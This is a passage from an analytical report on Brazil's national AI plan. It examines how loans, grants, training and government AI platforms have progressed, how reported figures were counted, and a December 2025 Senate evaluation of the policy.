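For the first line, the ministry's monitoring document *Objetivo Estratégico 2* (2026) reports that MGI had completed 18 cycles of structuring AI projects by March 2026, 45% of a target of 40. If each cycle corresponds to one project, the number tripled in ten months and reached 72% of the plan's original target of 25, which the ministry has since raised. But structuring means preparing a project, and the document doesn't give the number of working solutions.

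Federal bodies have enough ideas for AI projects. The AI laboratory at Enap, the national school of public administration, received 49 valid proposals from them for one round of support, according to Enap's *6ª Edição Janela GNova LIIA Aceleradores Digitais*.

Training was far behind. By May 2025, MGI had trained 12,000 people, and it would have had to train about 5,400 more a month to reach the target of 115,000 by the end of 2026. Renan Gaya, the ministry's director for public data infrastructure, said a lack of AI training was one of the main problems in surveys of 250 federal bodies, according to Serpro's *IA em Ação promove debate sobre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. The target may still be reachable with short online courses, and the plan's budget of R$8 million, about R$70 per person, would hardly pay for anything longer. MGI's monitoring document reports 356,479 certificates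 for public employees in the first quarter of 2026, but this figure covers all subjects, and the document does not list AI courses separately.

The shared platform got its funding on 30 September 2025, when MGI signed an agreement with CPQD, a telecommunications research centre, for a project called INSPIRE. The FNDCT is providing R$390 million over four years through Finep, according to ANBA's *Brazil invests in AI for public services*. That is more than five times the total for all three rounds of Finep's government calls. CPQD is to build generative AI platforms and use AI to catalogue and connect data that different parts of government hold separately, such as health records, education records and the register for social programmes. The government hopes to use the connected data to send people personalised messages about services.

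In a later presentation, Valadares described INSPIRE as a commission, meaning that MCTI chose one institution instead of asking companies to compete over separate problems, as Finep's calls do. This makes sense for infrastructure that every ministry will share, but a delay at CPQD could hold up much of the public-service axis. Fernandes told the Senate that R$100 million had gone into integrating public databases in 2025, which was probably the first year's share of INSPIRE's funding. The agreement runs until 2029, after the plan ends and almost three years after MGI's deadline for the platform.

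The R$1 billion sovereign cloud was progressing slowly. MGI wants 20% of federal bodies to use government cloud services by the end of 2026. By March, 13 were migrating, including the central bank and the social security institute. That is about 5% if the 250 bodies in Gaya's surveys are roughly all the federal bodies.

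## What was spent, what was delivered and how it has been judged

The largest result the government has reported is R$5.7 billion in loans for companies' AI projects, a quarter of the plan's R$23 billion. At least part of that total is counted from January 2023, a year and a half before the plan's launch. Grants were paid out much more slowly. The FNDCT's new IA Brasil programme paid out R$131.7 million in 2025, about 2% of the grants planned up to 2028. Even so, by November 2025 MCTI counted three-quarters of the structuring actions as delivered or begun.

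### The R$5.7 billion in loans

In August 2025 Valadares said Finep and the FNDCT had disbursed the whole R$5.7 billion to 787 AI projects. In October Luis Fernandes gave the Senate science committee the same total but divided it between Finep and BNDES, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). He said that by July 2025 Finep had supported 596 projects with R$4.5 billion and BNDES had supported 12 larger ones with R$1.2 billion. Valadares probably credited Finep with BNDES's share. Fernandes's projects add up to 608, which leaves 179 of Valadares's 787 unexplained. These may be small loans made through partner banks, which Valadares included and Fernandes did not mention.

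Fernandes gave no start date for the Finep loans, but Marconi Viana, a manager at BNDES, told the same hearing that the bank had financed 14 AI operations worth R$1.47 billion between January 2023 and October 2025. The R$1.2 billion is probably an earlier total from the same count, in which case it covers the eighteen months before the plan existed.

Finep's figure may well also include lending from before the plan. If Finep had lent all R$4.5 billion in the plan's first year, that would equal about half of the R$9.14 billion it received from the fund for lending in 2025, according to FNDCT (2026), which is a large share for one technology. The digital transformation of industry, the closest match to AI among the missions of Brazil's industrial policy, makes up only 23% of the value of Finep's loan projects, according to MCTI. AI's share could be higher because AI projects in farming or health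 belong to other missions, but it seems more likely that Finep's figure covers a longer period or uses a broad definition of AI.

BNDES's definition is broad. Viana said the bank counts projects that in some way include AI in the production process or the final product. Under that rule, a loan for a new factory could count in full if the factory had one AI inspection system. Neither Fernandes nor Valadares explained how Finep classifies its loans.

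Fernandes presented the lending as progress on Action 48, the R$9.1 billion line for industrial policy, and called it perhaps one of the plan's most significant advances. By July 2025, Finep alone had already passed the target of 500 projects set for 2028, which suggests that the agencies are counting loans they would have made anyway.

It is also unclear how much of the money companies have received. Valadares said the R$5.7 billion had been disbursed, while Fernandes spoke of supported projects and total investment. Lenders usually release large loans in stages, so Fernandes's description could include money not yet paid out.

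### Data centres and Embrapii

BNDES opened a R$2 billion credit line for data centres in 2024, but companies had taken up little of it. Fernandes reported R$180 million in support for one data centre by October 2025, about 9% of the line. Viana put the bank's lending for data infrastructure at R$200 million and said it was still analysing R$1.7 billion in AI projects of all kinds.

Valadares counted 166 co-financed AI projects at Embrapii, worth R$275 million, but did not say when they began. By October the total was about R$300 million, of which R$102 million came from the FNDCT, according to the Senado Federal transcript. About a third of the reported total is therefore public grant money, and the partners provide the rest.

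The FNDCT also plans to put R$80 million into a venture capital fund for AI startups. MCTI scheduled the call for a fund manager for early 2026, so none of this money had reached a startup by the end of 2025.

### Grants: contracted, committed and paid

The plan's grants are easiest to trace in the IA Brasil programme because the fund publishes itemised accounts. The amounts below are in R$ million.

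| IA Brasil item | Reported to the board, 10 December 2025 | Committed by year-end | Paid by year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data infrastructure | 124.9 | 134.3 | 123.6 |
| AI supercomputer | 100.0 | 28.4 | 0 |
| Ideia Terra Brasil (land and environmental data) | 44.0 | 44.0 | 0 |
| AI research networks | 19.2 | 19.2 | 8.1 |
| Total | 288.1 | 225.8 | 131.7 |

One project, almost certainly the INSPIRE platform for government, received 94% of the money paid. The supercomputer received nothing, and its share of the 2025 budget fell by R$71.6 million in the last three weeks of the year.

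The fund had used its entire grant budget at both dates, so the money that left IA Brasil must have gone to other programmes. According to FNDCT, existing projects advanced faster than expected and needed more money, which the fund took from initiatives planned for 2025, leaving them with 57.5% of what they needed. A new programme like IA Brasil was therefore vulnerable to cuts, and a delay in the supercomputer purchase made its money easy to move.

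The contracted amounts are much larger than the payments. In 2025 the fund agreed to provide R$470 million for Ideia Terra Brasil, carried out by the research network RNP, and about R$193 million for two CNPq initiatives. These are the AI research networks and a call, worth about R$100 million, for AI researchers in companies. The call is probably the one that CNPq opened in August 2026 with half that amount. With the R$390 million for INSPIRE, the total is about R$1.05 billion, excluding the supercomputer.

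| Source of money | Planned to 2028 (R$ billion) | Approved or contracted by late 2025 (R$ billion) | Paid (R$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 12.72 | 5.7, with BNDES loans from 2023 onwards | Unclear |
| FNDCT grants | 5.57 | About 1.05, IA Brasil only | 0.13 in 2025, IA Brasil only |

On these figures, the agencies had approved 45% of the planned credit and contracted about 19% of the planned grants. The credit percentage overstates the plan's effect because it includes older loans. Other FNDCT programmes also pay for AI research and products, so the grant percentage understates total grants for AI.

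To use the R$5 billion set aside for 2025 to 2029, IA Brasil would have to commit almost R$1.2 billion a year from 2026, more than five times what it committed in 2025. The supercomputer could account for much of the increase if the purchase goes ahead.

### Why there is no overall total

Adding these figures up would not give a reliable total for the plan. The grants outside IA Brasil include awards that officials classed as AI afterwards, and some of the reported sums are approvals while others are payments. Some money may also be counted twice, since Embrapii's public money comes from the FNDCT.

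The R$2.90 billion from the ordinary budget is even harder to trace, because no public table shows which budget lines belong to the plan. On private investment, Fernandes told the Senate that the government had wanted to include companies' investment plans but that businesses had resisted disclosing them.

Fernandes also said the plan included only confirmed sources of funding, although the ordinary-budget amount was only a projection.

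### From 31% to 74% of actions

In August 2025 Valadares reported that 31% of the plan's actions were delivered or started and that another 48% would start in the second half of the year. By November, 25 of the 54 structuring actions had delivered results and 15 more had begun, according to MCTI's *PBIA Working Group Launches Action Monitoring Dashboard* (2025). Together, these made up 74% of the structuring actions.

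The two counts may use different denominators. If the August figure covers only the 54 structuring actions, it means 17 of them, and the number rose by 23. If it also covers the 31 immediate-impact actions, it means about 26 of 85. Even if all 26 were structuring actions, the number rose by 14. A change of denominator could therefore explain only part of the jump. The smaller denominator seems more likely, because many immediate-impact actions were already running in July 2024 and would have raised the August percentage.

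More likely, the August figure was out of date. Other figures in the same presentation came from April and May, so the real interval may be closer to six months than three.

Some actions did start between August and November, when MGI signed the INSPIRE agreement and LNCC set up its commission for the supercomputer. One contract can also start several actions. According to Fernandes, the data infrastructure project alone covers several kinds of work that the plan lists separately. IA Brasil had only five approved initiatives in 2025, according to FNDCT, but they could account for many more actions.

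However, an action can evidently count as having "delivered results" long before it meets its target. MCTI gives two examples, the upgrade of Santos Dumont and the call for research networks. Petrobras paid for the upgrade under an older deal, and Márcia Pereira of LNCC told the Senate that Santos Dumont was still far from the plan's target of a top-five machine. CNPq chose the networks, but the fund had paid only R$8.1 million for them by the end of the year.

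The first National AI Olympiad, which LNCC's AI institute helped to organise, registered 716,000 students for its opening round. Sebrae, the small-business support agency, reported more than 130,000 enrolments in three free AI courses by October. Both figures are large for new programmes, but they cover only sign-ups, and neither organiser told the Senate how many people finished or what they learned.

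On regulation and governance, the government had published guides to responsible AI and launched an observatory that monitors AI in Brazil. The largest item in that area, the national centre for algorithmic transparency, was still in preparation.

### The dashboard

MCTI presented its monitoring dashboard to the plan's working group on 25 November 2025. Each participating agency supplies the information about its own work. In its announcement, the ministry described the dashboard as showing the progress of actions and did not mention spending.

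The group also decided to meet every 60 days instead of monthly. This was its fourth meeting in the six months since its creation, so the new schedule was close to the one it already kept. MCTI promised a report on the plan's first year for the next meeting, in January 2026, together with quarterly bulletins.

Caetano Penna of CGEE told the Senate in October that CGEE kept indicators, not included in the published plan, for tracking each action. Readers could answer most of the questions above from a dashboard showing those indicators, the plan's targets and the money paid, but very few from a count of actions under way.

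### The Senate evaluation

In December 2025 Senator Marcos Pontes completed an evaluation of national AI policy for the Senate's science committee (Senado Federal, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025). Pontes belongs to the Liberal Party (PL), the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro and the main opposition to Lula. He was Bolsonaro's science minister when the ministry issued the 2021 national AI strategy. The evaluation treats that strategy and the PBIA as one policy, so it covers Pontes's own work as well as his successors'.

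He used a framework that the Senate published in 2015, which has nine criteria, each with several questions. His evidence came from official documents, legislation and the public hearings of 2025. He did not examine contracts or measure the effects of any project, so the evaluation concerns the design and management of the policy more than its results. He judged eight criteria partly met and the ninth, risk management, insufficiently met.

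| Criterion | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Plans and objectives | No baseline figures and no record of the alternatives considered |
| Monitoring and evaluation | No set of indicators with a timetable for measuring them |
| Institutional basis | No AI law yet and no formal division of responsibilities |
| Participation | No regular channel for outside groups during implementation |
| Capacity and resources | Too few AI specialists in the civil service |
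| Budget | No public table of budget codes and spending |
| Coordination | Coordinating bodies lack clear powers over other agencies |
| Risk management | No systematic method, stress tests or contingency plans |
| Accountability | No regular progress reports |

The budget finding is the strongest. Pontes found no published table that identifies, year by year, the budget codes that make up the policy, the sums authorised and spent, and the programmes they belong to. The fund's accounts fill this gap for IA Brasil, but not for the ordinary budget or for AI projects in other programmes. Oddly, none of his six recommendations asks for such a table. They call for:

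- a public panel of indicators
- multi-year funding for AI research centres
- training outside the richer regions
- a permanent coordinating body
- rules on auditing algorithms
- incentives for companies that meet ethical and technical standards

Other findings are weaker. The PBIA has a target for every action and a deadline for most of them, although Pontes wrote that both the plan and the 2021 strategy lack quantified targets and explicit time horizons. His criticism may be fair to the strategy. The plan does lack a baseline for judging whether its targets would improve anything. He also recommended a panel of indicators without mentioning the dashboard that MCTI had presented the month before.

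Judging the two documents together makes it hard to tell which one a criticism is about. It also makes the criticisms less convincing as partisan attacks, because several of them apply to the strategy from his own time as minister. At the October hearing he had congratulated Fernandes on the plan's results.

The December text is the rapporteur's proposal. It ends with a draft message to the president with the number and date still blank, so it does not by itself show that the committee adopted the findings.

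### The ministry's defence and other checks

The ministry defended the plan at the hearing on 22 October, before Pontes finished his evaluation. Fernandes called the hearing a first public account of the plan and insisted that the plan was already being carried out. He said Brazil could not match American or Chinese spending but was on a level with European countries. He gave no figures for this comparison, which depends heavily on whether the other countries' totals also consist mainly of loans.

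Fernandes's best argument was that the plan would not exist without the law Congress passed to bar the government from freezing the FNDCT's money. The year-end accounts partly support him, since the fund spent its whole grant budget. But the law protects the fund as a whole, and it did not stop money from moving out of IA Brasil in December.

The fund has planned its own evaluations for 2025 and 2026. According to MCTI, CGEE is to assess Finep's lending, both direct and through partner banks, and the University of São Paulo is to study support for startups. The lending study could be the most useful for the PBIA if it estimates how many projects companies would have carried out without a loan. But CGEE is not fully independent, because it helped draft the plan and now supports the group that monitors it.

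The federal audit court, TCU, was also preparing a report on the FNDCT's governance and procedures. The fund's board expected to receive it before July 2026. The report could help explain why grants take so long to reach projects, but it is not an audit of the AI plan.
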